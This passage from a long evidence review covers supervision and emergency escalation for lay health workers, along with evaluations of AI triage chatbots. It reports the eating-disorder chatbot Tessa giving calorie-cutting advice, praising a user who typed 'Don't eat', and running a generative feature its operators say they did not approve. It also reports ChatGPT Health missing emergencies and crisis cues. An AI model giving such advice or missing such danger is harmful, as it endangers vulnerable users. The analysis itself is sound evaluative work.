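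The 2018 review also includes a statistical model that estimates how much each ingredient adds when the others stay the same. Group problem-solving, in which staff work out together why care is going wrong and what to change, added 13.6 points, and training added 6.4. Supervision added 1.0, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 3.9. That is far below the 14.8 points for supervision alone, partly because the model includes a baseline of 7.6 points for any strategy before counting its ingredients. It would therefore predict 8.6 points for supervision alone, most of which is not specific to supervision. Workers may improve partly because someone has taken an interest in their work. The model explains only about a fifth of the variation between results, so its estimate for supervision is rough.

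There is no usable estimate of how much supervision improves lay workers' performance. *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices* (Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2022) found only four supervision trials with lay workers, and the trials' results varied too much to summarise. The 2026 reanalysis has enough studies of lay workers to estimate the effects of only two strategies, training alone (2.4 points) and digital tools (6.7 points). Supervision might well matter more to a lay worker with nine days' training than to a nurse, because the lay worker has more left to learn. The 2022 analysis gives this some support, since it found that supervision helped professionals more where their performance was poor to begin with.

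These studies also measure what workers do, which matters only if patients benefit. Rowe and colleagues put the correlation between improvements in practice and improvements in patients' health at 0.7, where 1 is perfect. That is fairly strong, but most of the work studied consists of tasks with a correct answer, such as choosing which drug to give. Correct practice is harder to define in therapy, and in SUMMIT, fidelity did not correlate with patients' outcomes.

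### Performance dashboards in Mali

Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard*, gave all their workers the same intensive supervision and varied one tool, the dashboard. The trial covered 148 community health workers on the edge of Bamako, Mali's capital, who went door to door looking for sick people and treated children at home. Eight full-time supervisors each oversaw 15 to 20 workers.

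Once a month, the supervisor spent at least an hour visiting households without the worker to ask what care they had received. She spent at least another hour watching the worker on her rounds, and then the two of them talked in private for about 45 minutes. They also met in a group every week. Few lay workers get this much supervision. The household visits also let supervisors question families the worker had not visited, which is impossible with recordings.

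The supervisor brought a dashboard to the private talk with about half the workers, chosen at random. It showed how many homes the worker had visited in the previous month, what share of sick children she had treated within 24 hours of first symptoms, and what share she had treated without any of 23 possible errors. It also showed the best performer's figures next to hers.

Over six months, personal feedback using the dashboard led to about 40 extra home visits per worker per month (confidence interval 4 to 76), on top of roughly 500. Prompt treatment and error-free treatment rose by 4 to 5 points more than in the control group, but chance could explain both differences, so there is no clear evidence that the feedback improved the quality of care. The trial may understate the effect, because the same supervisors looked after both groups and could use the weekly meetings to pass on what they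 had learned from the dashboards. Some of the errors were also beyond the workers' control, such as not giving zinc to children with diarrhoea when the whole country had run out of it.

Both groups improved far more than the dashboard can explain. Between the last three months of 2015 and the following half-year, visits rose from 294 to 522 a month, and error-free treatment of children rose from 50% to 67%. This improvement can't be confidently credited to supervision, because every worker was supervised and there was no unsupervised group for comparison. Nearly half the workers had also just started the job and would probably have improved with practice anyway.

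The gains eventually levelled off. Whidden and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that dashboards arrived late and left supervisors less time for the rest of their work. They also cite a trial in India, where community health workers who tracked their own performance on an app made 21.5% more visits than their peers. But visits declined over time in both groups, and the trial's researchers blamed cuts in ordinary supervision. If they were right, the app helped but did not make up for the lost supervision.

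### What happens when programmes expand

Researchers call the loss of effect between a trial and routine care a "voltage drop". Reduced supervision is an obvious possible cause, because trials budget for supervisors' time and health ministries often don't. Rowe and colleagues' 2022 analysis put the median cost of a supervisory visit at $46 per worker, based on the few studies with usable figures.

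Rowe and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that surveys in eight countries found no meaningful effect of training and supervision as ordinary programmes deliver them. Whidden and colleagues cite evaluations of national schemes in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Malawi, where community health workers treated common childhood illnesses. The evaluators found inadequate supervision, poor performance, and no significant effect on child deaths or on whether parents sought care. Lack of supervision may explain why the schemes failed, but a programme that can't pay for supervisors may also run short of drugs and transport, and the evaluations can't separate these causes.

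The Friendship Bench is a better test, because the same therapy has gone through a trial in Harare, a rural trial and a large expansion. In 2016 the University of Zimbabwe formally handed the programme over to Harare's health department, and it spread to 36 clinics in three cities. Verhey, Chitiyo and colleagues (2022), in *Using the RE-AIM framework to evaluate the implementation*, inspected all of them in late 2019. They had planned to use three years of clinic records, but the records were unreliable because nobody had trained the lay workers to keep them, and data came only from clinics where the supervisors still got regular guidance from the research team.

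By then, lay workers who had taken part in the Harare trial were doing some of the supervision. They helped the others with referrals, regular debriefing and records, but some clinics had nobody in this role. District health promotion officers oversaw the programme, as they had in the trial. *Economic threshold analysis of delivering a task-sharing treatment for common mental disorders* (Healey, Verhey and colleagues, 2021) assumed that an officer spent 30 minutes a week at each clinic. A clinic could have as many as 14 lay workers, so each could get about two minutes a week. Lay workers in the trial had much more supervision, including weekly groups and recorded sessions.

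Nobody knows whether this made results worse, though it would be reasonable to expect so. Verhey and colleagues had no reliable data on whether patients recovered, but they did measure reach, a score that combined the share of adult patients whom the clinic screened with the share of those screening positive who started therapy. Reach averaged 34% in small clinics, 15% in large ones and 9% in medium-sized ones. Healey and colleagues studied whether the expansion was worth its cost. Their main calculation assumed that the therapy worked as well as it had in the Harare trial, and they concluded that it would still be good value if the effect were considerably weaker. Because they assumed the effect rather than measuring it, their study doesn't help to establish what supervision contributes.

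Patients in routine care may also benefit less because they don't come back. Patena, Adenikinju and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention*, reviewed seven studies of the Friendship Bench, all from Zimbabwe. In one, which covered the programme between 2010 and 2014, only 5.7% of patients had four or more sessions, whereas patients in the Harare trial typically had five. Someone who comes once gets very little problem-solving therapy, however well her counsellor is supervised. A supervisor who asks about missed appointments, as Ana's did, might reduce dropout, but a clerk who phoned patients might do the same.

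### The rural trial in Bikita

*Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (2023) reports a trial in Bikita, a rural district of Zimbabwe. The researchers randomized 16 health facilities and recruited 516 people who had both HIV and symptoms of a common mental disorder. They mainly tested whether the Friendship Bench helped people take their HIV drugs, and found no significant effect. Average adherence was already close to 90% in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

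The effect on mental health was modest and did not last. At three, six and nine months, bench patients' scores on the 14-point local questionnaire had fallen by about 1.6 points more than the control group's. At twelve months there was no longer a difference. On the standard depression questionnaire, the two groups improved about equally throughout. In Harare, by contrast, symptoms of depression after six months were far less common among bench patients than among the other patients.

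The results differed because the control group improved in Bikita but had stayed ill in Harare. The control patients in Bikita had brief counselling from nurses with training in mental health care. People in the Bikita trial also started, on average, only a point above the questionnaire's threshold for a disorder, so many would have dropped below it with time. Weaker supervision is a less likely explanation. After the initial training, the lay workers in Bikita worked under ordinary conditions, presumably with less specialist help than their colleagues in Harare. But poor supervision ought to have led to poor results among the bench patients, and nearly nine in ten of them attended all six sessions and, over six months, the group improved about as much as the bench patients in Harare had.

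This makes weak supervision a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. If patients in Bikita would have improved anyway, the bench contributed less to their improvement than it did to the same improvement in Harare, and less skilful therapy might be one reason. Bikita's patients were also about ten years older, and all of them had HIV. The effect in Bikita had faded by twelve months, but the Harare trial reported results only at six, so the benefit may have faded there too.

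A fair test would vary supervision between clinics that run the same programme for similar patients. *Optimising implementation strategies of the first scaleup*, a protocol from the Friendship Bench expansion, describes a plan that could include such a test. The researchers would compare the programme's best and worst clinics, identify what the best ones do differently, and try it in a randomized trial among the worst ones.

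### Which parts have evidence of their own

The evidence is strongest for feedback on a worker's actual practice. It comes from the Malian trial and from studies of audit with feedback, in which someone summarises a worker's record and goes through it with her. In Rowe and colleagues' 2022 analysis, the median effect was 10.1 points for audit with feedback and 10.7 for routine supervision, which in many programmes consists of much the same activities. Adding routine supervision to a programme that already had other measures, such as training, gained only 4.1 points, an estimate based on four comparisons.

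In the same analysis, the effect of supervision was 14 to 21 points larger where supervisors worked through problems with staff, and 9 to 12 points larger where supervisors were themselves supervised. Checklists and training for supervisors made no clear difference. These differences may not be due to the supervision methods, because the studies differed in many other ways and, with so many features tested, one or two could stand out by luck. Still, joint problem-solving resembles a good case review, and its larger effect fits the strong results for group problem-solving. The benefit of supervising the supervisors, which *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* also calls promising, fits the arrangement in Colombia.

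How often supervisors should meet workers remains unclear. In a malaria trial where primary school teachers treated patients, monthly supervision did better than supervision every two months by 7.5 points. Among professionals, more visits were not associated with better practice. Whidden and colleagues cite a similar conflict. In Madagascar, community health workers who were supervised less often performed worse, but in Kenya, frequency made no difference to how well they followed guidelines.

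None of these researchers varied the limits on whom a worker may treat, the test of her competence, the route for dangerous cases, the support for her own distress or the naming of someone responsible for the care. The case for these parts rests only on plausibility, though for some of them it is strong. For example, we don't need a trial to know that a lay worker with a suicidal patient needs someone to call.

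Average results are a poor guide to safety. If supervision prevented one death per thousand patients, average depression scores would hardly change. The small average gains from supervision therefore don't show whether it greatly benefits a few patients.

Lay workers' weekly supervisors probably do not have to be mental health specialists. In Harare they were health promotion officers, and in Colombia they were women who had recently led the same groups. The Malian supervisors' main advantage seems to have been time, since they had no other duties. But a psychologist supported the lay supervisors in Colombia, and psychologists and psychiatrists supported the officers in Harare. Neither trial tested what happens without those specialists.

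## How a dangerous case reaches someone qualified

Having someone to call is not enough to get a patient to help. After Rosa began counting her tablets, six things had to happen. She had to show some sign of the danger, which she did by mentioning the tablets. Ana had to recognise it, decide that it was beyond her and reach her supervisor. Rosa then had to get to the psychiatrist. Finally, Ana had to hear how it turned out, because she would go on seeing Rosa. Some cases are lost at every step, so a service can recognise most emergencies and still get only a minority of the patients to a doctor.

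### Asking about suicide

*A suicide safety protocol with vulnerable populations with chronic physical health conditions* (Sardana, Oo and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps in unusual detail. The protocol comes from a randomized trial in northern Thailand, where non-specialist counsellors treated displaced people from Myanmar who had diabetes or high blood pressure. The counsellors used the Common Elements Treatment Approach (CETA), a set of standard talking-therapy techniques from which they chose those that suited each patient.

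The counsellors asked patients about suicide at every session, and research staff asked again at each assessment. A patient who reported suicidal thoughts answered four more questions, which placed her at one of three risk levels: low for thoughts alone, medium for thoughts with a plan, and high for thoughts with a plan and the means to carry it out. If the risk was low, the counsellor contacted her supervisor after the session. If it was medium or high, she phoned the supervisor immediately, while the patient was still with her. If she couldn't tell which level applied, she called the supervisor into the session.

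Under these rules, the counsellor doesn't have to weigh whether a case is bad enough to disturb her supervisor, and being unsure is a reason to call. That probably matters most to new counsellors, many of whom were uneasy about high-risk patients until they had practised with their supervisors.

The counsellor and patient then spent 20 to 30 minutes on a safety plan, which might include a promise to stay safe for the next 24 hours or a relative who would keep watch. The counsellor recorded the risk level within a day, and her supervisor checked the record. The counsellor herself phoned high-risk patients or visited them at home, at first as often as twice a day, so she always knew what had happened to them.

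At the first assessment, 13 of 224 people (5.8%) reported suicidal thoughts. Nine were rated low risk, two medium and two high. One of the nine, a 45-year-old widow, told her counsellor at their first session that she planned to take poison, and the counsellor raised her to medium. A service that asked only once would have left her at low. Nobody knows how many other patients had such thoughts but never mentioned them. Sardana and colleagues accept that risk levels poorly predict who will attempt suicide, but defend theirs as a way to make care consistent. The levels are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly to phone a patient, but a low rating is not a reason to stop asking about suicidal thoughts.

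A lay worker can escalate a case and still keep treating the patient. *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms* (Munetsi, Simms and colleagues, 2018) examines the 75 participants in Harare's Friendship Bench trial who had suicidal thoughts when they joined. The bench reduced their symptoms by 5.4 points more than usual care did, compared with 4.9 points for everyone else. Lay workers can apparently go on treating such patients, provided that someone has ruled out suicidal intent, as the Harare team did. *Readiness of Allied Professionals to Join the Mental Health Workforce* describes a similar arrangement, in which lay counsellors who work with young refugees ask about suicide but leave the full risk assessment to the specialist child and adolescent service. In a pilot with 55 young people, 48% had suicidal thoughts or plans, so these counsellors escalate cases routinely.

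All this assumes that the supervisor answers. Several managers told Kemp and colleagues that they had planned to visit their workers monthly but found the travel impossible, so they supervised by phone and text message. One programme ran a WhatsApp group in which colleagues answered each other's questions while a supervisor read along and stepped in when necessary. That is an easy way to deal with ordinary doubts, but a counsellor at Rosa's door needs a supervisor who answers the phone.

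### A sick child in the village

There are better numbers for sick children. In integrated community case management, community health workers treat children under five close to home for fever, diarrhoea and fast breathing. The worker must send a child to a health facility immediately if the child has any of a few danger signs: convulsions, vomiting everything, being unable to drink or breastfeed, or being unusually sleepy or unconscious. Parents will usually report these signs if asked, and the worker can see some of them herself.

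Workers often don't check sick children for every danger sign. *Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia* reports that workers assessed 62% of children for all four general danger signs and referred 54% of those who needed referral. *Testing a simplified tool and training package* compared two groups of workers in Tanganyika, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Workers who had a simpler form and new training assessed 63% of children for every relevant sign and correctly referred 20 of the 23 who had one. Workers without them assessed only 26% for every sign and correctly referred 7 of 14. The numbers are small and the study was not randomized, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many workers don't check fully because their tools make it hard.

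Matte, Ntaro and colleagues (2023), in *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care*, reviewed records of 18,430 visits in Bugoye, in rural Uganda. Workers noted a danger sign in 229 children and referred 177 of them, or 77%. They referred six of the 15 whose only complaint was a cough or fast breathing. The 77% looks better than the Ethiopian figure partly because it excludes children whose danger signs the worker missed. Some children recorded as not referred may also have been referred, since a volunteer can forget to tick the box.

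The family still has to make the journey. *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues, 2018) followed 136 referred children in the same area. Workers texted the research team about each referral, and a researcher searched the health centre's registers and visited the family two to three weeks later. Of the caregivers, 89% had taken the child somewhere for further care and 75% had gone to the local health centre. The share of referrals that led to a health centre visit was 79% on weekdays but only 58% at weekends. Caregivers who did not go there mostly said that the child had improved, they had no time, another provider was easier to reach or they had other children to look after.

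Bugoye's programme was well supported, whereas Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children*, studied 6,286 children with suspected severe malaria under routine conditions in three countries. Referral to a facility with an inpatient ward succeeded for 65% in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 57% in Uganda and 41% in Nigeria. The Congolese figure makes referral from village workers look more successful than it was, because most of those children had started at a health centre. *Pre-referral Rectal Artesunate Treatment by Community-Based Treatment Providers* reports that 90% to 99% of patients completed referral in an earlier trial of rectal artesunate, a suppository that slows the disease during the journey.

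The drug had saved lives in that trial but did not improve survival in routine use. One likely reason is incomplete treatment in hospital. None of the Nigerian children whom Hetzel and colleagues monitored there received the tablets needed to complete the treatment before going home. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no "magic bullet" in weak health systems* concludes more generally that recognition, referral and later treatment all have to work, or the child is likely to die or suffer lasting harm.

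*Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a 2014 systematic review, found a median referral completion rate of 67% across six studies. If workers refer 54% of the children who need it, as in Ethiopia, and 67% of those children complete the referral, about 36 of every 100 who need referral reach a facility, far fewer than the guidelines intend. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different places.

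Completing a referral also does not ensure that a child gets better. In Bugoye, children who reached the health centre were no more likely to have improved than those who did not. Parents may have stayed at home because their child was getting better, or the health centre may have had little to offer. Jarolimova and colleagues also suggest that the referral rules may cover children who would have recovered anyway.

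A worker can learn whether she is referring the right children only if someone tells her. *Monitoring iCCM referral systems* describes how clinicians in Bugoye are meant to do this. The worker gives the family a referral form, and the clinician who sees the child keeps the top half and sends the bottom half back to her with advice on care at home. But earlier checks there and elsewhere in Africa had found that few forms reached the health centre, or could not establish how many did.

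### How well chatbots recognise an emergency

The best-known test of an AI service at the recognition step examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for questions about health and wellness. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, calls the test the product's first independent safety evaluation. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department now, and the researchers compared its choice with the judgement of three physicians.

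According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary of the results, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the physicians did, and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency, and Mount Sinai adds that it triaged textbook emergencies correctly. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to suggest less urgent care when friends or family had played down the symptoms.

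OpenAI objected that people using the product add details over a conversation rather than sending a single message. According to Digital Health Insights, the researchers had anticipated this. Their cases were clear and complete, and they thought it unlikely that the chatbot would do better with the partial or contradictory accounts that real patients give.

A more damaging criticism is that the 52% comes from only four cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traced it to 33 failures in 64 answers about an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone who lacks insulin), each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and a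 physician who reviewed the material for the rebuttal did not agree that she had to go to an emergency department at once. The 52% therefore mostly reflects a disagreement about one asthma attack and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested six models from early 2026 on the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions, with three other formats.

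| Format | Answers at an acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the miss rate on emergencies tripled. However, every "miss" in the patient-style free answers was only one level of urgency too low. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones now, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if", so they often scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24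 to 48 hours. The reviewing physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe.

The rebuttal also has limits. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice as well as the scoring. One physician's view of 23 answers can't establish that the advice is safe, and the researchers tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health. In their first experiment, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when they could answer freely. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage, but the researchers dropped that claim after a larger experiment suggested the opposite.

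Whichever side of the dispute is right, no one has a usable miss rate for a chatbot in real use. The estimates on these four cases range from 17% to 52%, and all come from tests with a single message and a single reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. But conversation may not solve the problem. Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions an earlier British study, with a different design, in which general-purpose chatbots triaged users wrongly most of the time.

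In about 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or watch for. A CETA counsellor who is unsure calls her supervisor, whereas these models left the second assessment to the patient. Such advice is sensible for a calm adult with a glucose meter, but much less useful to someone who is confused, alone or frightened of what she may find.

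### Suicidal users

eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that, in the Mount Sinai team's tests, a crisis-support message sometimes appeared when a user described suicidal thoughts without a method, but failed to appear when the user described a more concrete plan. This is nearly the reverse of the CETA rules, under which a plan moves a patient from low risk to medium. Rosa, who has counted her tablets, has suicidal thoughts, a plan and the means. Ana's supervisor would treat Rosa as high risk, but on this evidence she might be less likely to see the message than someone with vaguer thoughts.

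Trials that report no crises offer little reassurance, because researchers tend to exclude suicidal people. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, gave 19 Romanian students a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use between weekly group sessions with counsellors. Nothing went wrong in just over a month. But the researchers had screened out students with suicidal ideation or a current psychiatric disorder, so the trial was a weak test of whether the chatbot would miss someone in danger.

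### A phone number, an alert or a person

Once software recognises danger, it can show the patient a phone number, alert a member of staff, or connect her to a person while she is still there. Any of these might count as escalation in a product description, but they leave very different amounts of work to the patient.

If the software only shows a phone number, the patient must decide that the message applies to her, call, wait and explain herself again to a stranger. The service can log that the message appeared, but not whether she called or what happened afterwards. In Bugoye, a quarter of the families did not reach the local health centre even though a neighbour they trusted had examined the child and told them to go. A message on a screen is unlikely to do better with people in despair.

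An alert makes staff responsible for the next step. *Trial for the Prevention of Depression (TriPoD) in final-year secondary students*, a 2015 protocol that predates today's chatbots, shows that this takes little technology. When a student reports suicidal thoughts or behaviour on an online questionnaire, software immediately notifies the researchers, who give the student's name to the school counsellor. The counsellor contacts the student to offer support, even if she ignores the pop-up message and email advising her to seek help. In *Guided Act and Feel Indonesia (GAF-ID)*, a protocol for an online depression programme with lay counsellors, clinical psychologists phone participants only if there is a suicidal crisis or serious deterioration.

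An alert works only if the service can identify and reach the user, and if someone reads the alert in time. The school trial had participants' names, counsellors briefed in advance, and questionnaires on known dates. A chatbot that Rosa opens at one in the morning may have only her email address. The AI family doctor in Beijing has an advantage because each patient whose case it forwards already has a contracted doctor.

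In a direct handover, the patient only has to stay. The CETA counsellor hands over directly when she phones her supervisor with the patient present, and a call handler at NHS 111, England's health advice line, can do it by transferring the caller to a clinician. Software could do it by bringing a clinician into the chat. Direct handover is the most expensive option because someone qualified has to be free at all hours. A charity that closes its helpline and offers a chatbot, as the American charity behind Tessa did, loses the people who could have taken over.

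### Counting the missed cases

The number of dangerous cases that a service fails to recognise is the product of four quantities:

**missed cases = contacts × share dangerous × share the provider misses × share a later review also misses**

In an illustrative service with 10,000 contacts, 100 (1%) are dangerous, which is close to the 1.2% of visits in Bugoye at which workers noted a danger sign. A lay worker who recognises 80% of the dangerous cases misses 20. If her supervisor's case review catches half of those, 10 remain. An AI service with no review must recognise 90% of the dangerous cases to miss only 10.

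It must also avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose the AI has a specificity of 95%, meaning it raises no alarm for 95% of the contacts that are not dangerous. The other 5% of these 9,900 contacts produce 495 false alarms on top of the 90 true ones. Someone has to answer all 585, and only about one in six or seven will be real. At ten minutes each, they would take a qualified person nearly 100 hours. A developer can usually make software catch more emergencies by having it raise the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. An alarm that only shows a phone number on the screen doesn't need staff to answer it, which may be part of its appeal.

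The 90% target depends heavily on the human service that the AI replaces. If workers pass on only 54% of dangerous cases, as in Ethiopia, and a review catches half of the rest, 23 of every 100 are still missed, so the AI needs to recognise only 77%. If nobody reviews the workers' cases, the AI needs to recognise only 54%. The target is therefore lowest where supervision has already broken down. An AI service may also see many more people than the workers could, and at the same miss rate it would overlook more cases in total, although some of those people would otherwise have had nobody to notice them.

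The last term in the formula is easy to underestimate because it concerns only cases the provider has already missed. These are likely to be harder, and a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the provider will catch few of them. The review also has to happen soon enough. A weekly case review brought out Rosa's drinking in time, but it would come too late for a child with convulsions.

The formula also leaves out whether patients reach a clinician once their cases are recognised. In the illustrative lay service, the worker and her supervisor together recognise 90 of the 100 dangerous cases. In Bugoye, 75% of families got to the local health centre. If the 90 patients reach a clinician at the same rate, about 68 do. An AI that recognised all 100 cases and showed each patient a phone number would match this only if 68 of them rang and got through, and the service could not tell whether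 they had.

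## Services where software took the place of human staff

Few organisations have openly replaced the people who deliver care with software. The best-known case is the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a large American charity. In 2023 it decided to close its staffed helpline and offer a chatbot called Tessa, then took Tessa offline days before the switch.

### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

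The National Eating Disorders Association's helpline had run for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers at any one time, many of whom had recovered from an eating disorder themselves. They gave information, pointed people towards treatment and listened. One volunteer, a 20-year-old student, remembered messages from a suicidal girl who said she was 11. The girl had just told her parents about her eating disorder, and they had replied that they didn't believe in eating disorders.

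Conversations like that were part of the charity's case for closing the helpline. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of them involved suicide, self-harm or child abuse. Managers told volunteers that the charity now counted as a "mandated reporter", legally required to report such cases, and that this had raised its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, said the volunteers had no crisis training and that people in crisis should contact 988, the national suicide line. The helpline also could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days.

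The staff gave a different explanation. They felt overwhelmed and had asked for more colleagues and continuing training, according to Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*. When NEDA refused to recognise their union, they held an election and won. Four days after the result became official, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs. NEDA denies that the union influenced the decision. The timing looks bad for NEDA, but the waiting times and legal worries were also real, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

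NEDA also denied that Tessa was a replacement. A spokesperson told Vice that it was "a completely different program offering". But in a recording NPR obtained of the call that ended the staff's jobs, the chair of the board announced "a transition to Tessa", expected around June 1. The charity invited volunteers to stop taking helpline conversations and test the chatbot instead. The spokesperson and the chair were both right in a way, because Tessa did not do what the helpline had done, but someone who came to the charity for help after June 1 would have found Tessa.

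Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that designed Tessa. Tessa offered a several-week course on body image based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It had a limited set of prewritten replies, so it couldn't "go off the rails", Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR. She also said it was not a listening ear in the way the helpline had been.

Her team had tested Tessa in a randomized trial of 700 women aged 18 to 30 who were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Tessa and half went on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the Tessa group at three and six months, but the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is respectable evidence for prevention, but the trial excluded anyone with a current eating disorder, and the helpline's users included people who were already ill, some of them in danger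 and some of them children. Because the trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, it also could not show how the chatbot would compare with a volunteer.

The developers had already warned, in a separate study of the chatbot's conversations, that it sometimes praised dangerous answers. When it asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply told her to pat herself on the back. A volunteer would be very unlikely to make that mistake, and a supervisor who read the exchange afterwards would have seen it at once. The developers fixed some of these problems.

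In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published advice she had received from Tessa, which included cutting calories, weighing herself regularly and aiming for steady weight loss. Such advice is common for dieters but dangerous for someone with anorexia. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA officials at first called her claims a lie in a post, which they deleted after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, obtained similar replies. NEDA withdrew Tessa and said it "may have given information that was harmful".

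None of this advice was in the script. Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in an upgrade the year before, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told the charity and that it would never have agreed. Either way, people were by then using a different product from the one in the trial. If a lay counsellor had switched to a new treatment mid-programme, her supervisor would probably have heard about it within a week or two. The developers, the charity and the vendor each oversaw part of this service, but it was a member of the public who found the fault.

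The evidence that Tessa gave harmful advice is good, since two people reproduced it and the charity admitted it. There is no documented case of the advice making a user's illness worse, and no figure for how often Tessa gave it. Simple failures to help may have been more common. A volunteer who tried Tessa got links unrelated to her questions, and when Vice typed "I hate my body", the chatbot did not respond. The argument that some care is better than none has some force when the alternative is an 11-day wait, but a quick reply does little for a suicidal person if it ignores what they wrote.

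### From nurses to call handlers in England

England had tried something similar a decade earlier, on a far larger scale and while keeping more of the supervision. NHS Direct, a national phone line that opened in 1998, employed nurses to assess callers. NHS 111 replaced it from 2013. The people who answer most NHS 111 calls have a few weeks' training and no clinical qualification. They read out questions from a program called NHS Pathways, which chooses each question based on the previous answer and ends with an instruction, such as sending an ambulance or telling the caller to see a doctor within a day.

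NHS Direct's nurses also used software, but they could decide it was wrong about a particular caller. NHS 111's call handlers are supposed to follow it. The judgement therefore moved from the person on the phone to the clinicians who wrote the questions and to other clinicians in the call centre, who take calls that handlers transfer to them. Managers also audit samples of recorded calls. NHS 111 kept four of the parts of supervision in a good lay programme: a narrow scope, training with a test, observation and a way to refer hard cases.

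The Department of Health commissioned researchers at the University of Sheffield to evaluate the pilots. They compared four areas that introduced NHS 111 in 2010 and 2011 with similar areas that had not, before and after the change. The new service handled about 277,000 calls in the pilot areas in its first year. Attendance at emergency departments did not change significantly. Ambulance call-outs rose by 2.9% (confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%), although one aim had been to relieve the emergency services. Most users who answered a survey were satisfied.

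One would expect more ambulances to be sent if cautious software replaced nurses who could reassure worried callers. But the researchers measured demand for services, so their comparison could not show how many dangerous cases the handlers missed, or whether nurses had missed fewer.

William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014 after several GPs had failed to recognise that his chest infection was serious. His mother had phoned NHS 111 the day before he died. NHS England's inquiry, published in January 2016, found that the questions in NHS Pathways were not sensitive enough to the signs of sepsis, and that a clinician would have been more likely to notice how ill he was and ask further questions.

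Doctors had seen William in the weeks before the call, and an out-of-hours GP spoke to his mother by phone afterwards. The inquiry listed failures at each of these points, so this was not simply a case of software failing where a nurse would have succeeded. The GP's review made no difference, partly because he had no access to William's medical records and knew only what he could learn in one conversation.

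NHS England later moved partway back towards using clinicians, but kept the call handlers and the software. In 2017 only 22% of NHS 111 calls involved a clinical assessment, and the health service aimed to raise this to more than 30% within a year. Of the services described here, NHS 111 comes closest to a successful replacement. It has taken many millions of calls, and its designers kept a clinician available for most of them. Nobody has established whether it is as safe as NHS Direct was.

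### Kaiser Permanente's mental health triage

A very similar change has caused a long dispute in California. Kaiser Permanente, which is both an insurer and a care provider, decides what treatment its members need and then supplies it. Newsday reported that in March 2026 about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health staff in Northern California went on strike for a day over fears that AI was replacing therapists. Kaiser denied that AI was replacing them.

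The fullest account of what changed comes from the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents the strikers and has been negotiating a contract with Kaiser since 2025. NUHW (2026) describes the old arrangement in a complaint to state and federal regulators. A member who phoned about depression spoke for 10 to 15 minutes to a licensed therapist, who took a brief history, asked about suicide and made a preliminary diagnosis. The therapist could send the caller to an emergency department or book an appointment, either an urgent one within 48 hours or an ordinary one within ten working days. Therapists new to this work watched an experienced colleague for four weeks and then took calls while the colleague watched them. Kaiser expected them to need about a year to become fully competent.

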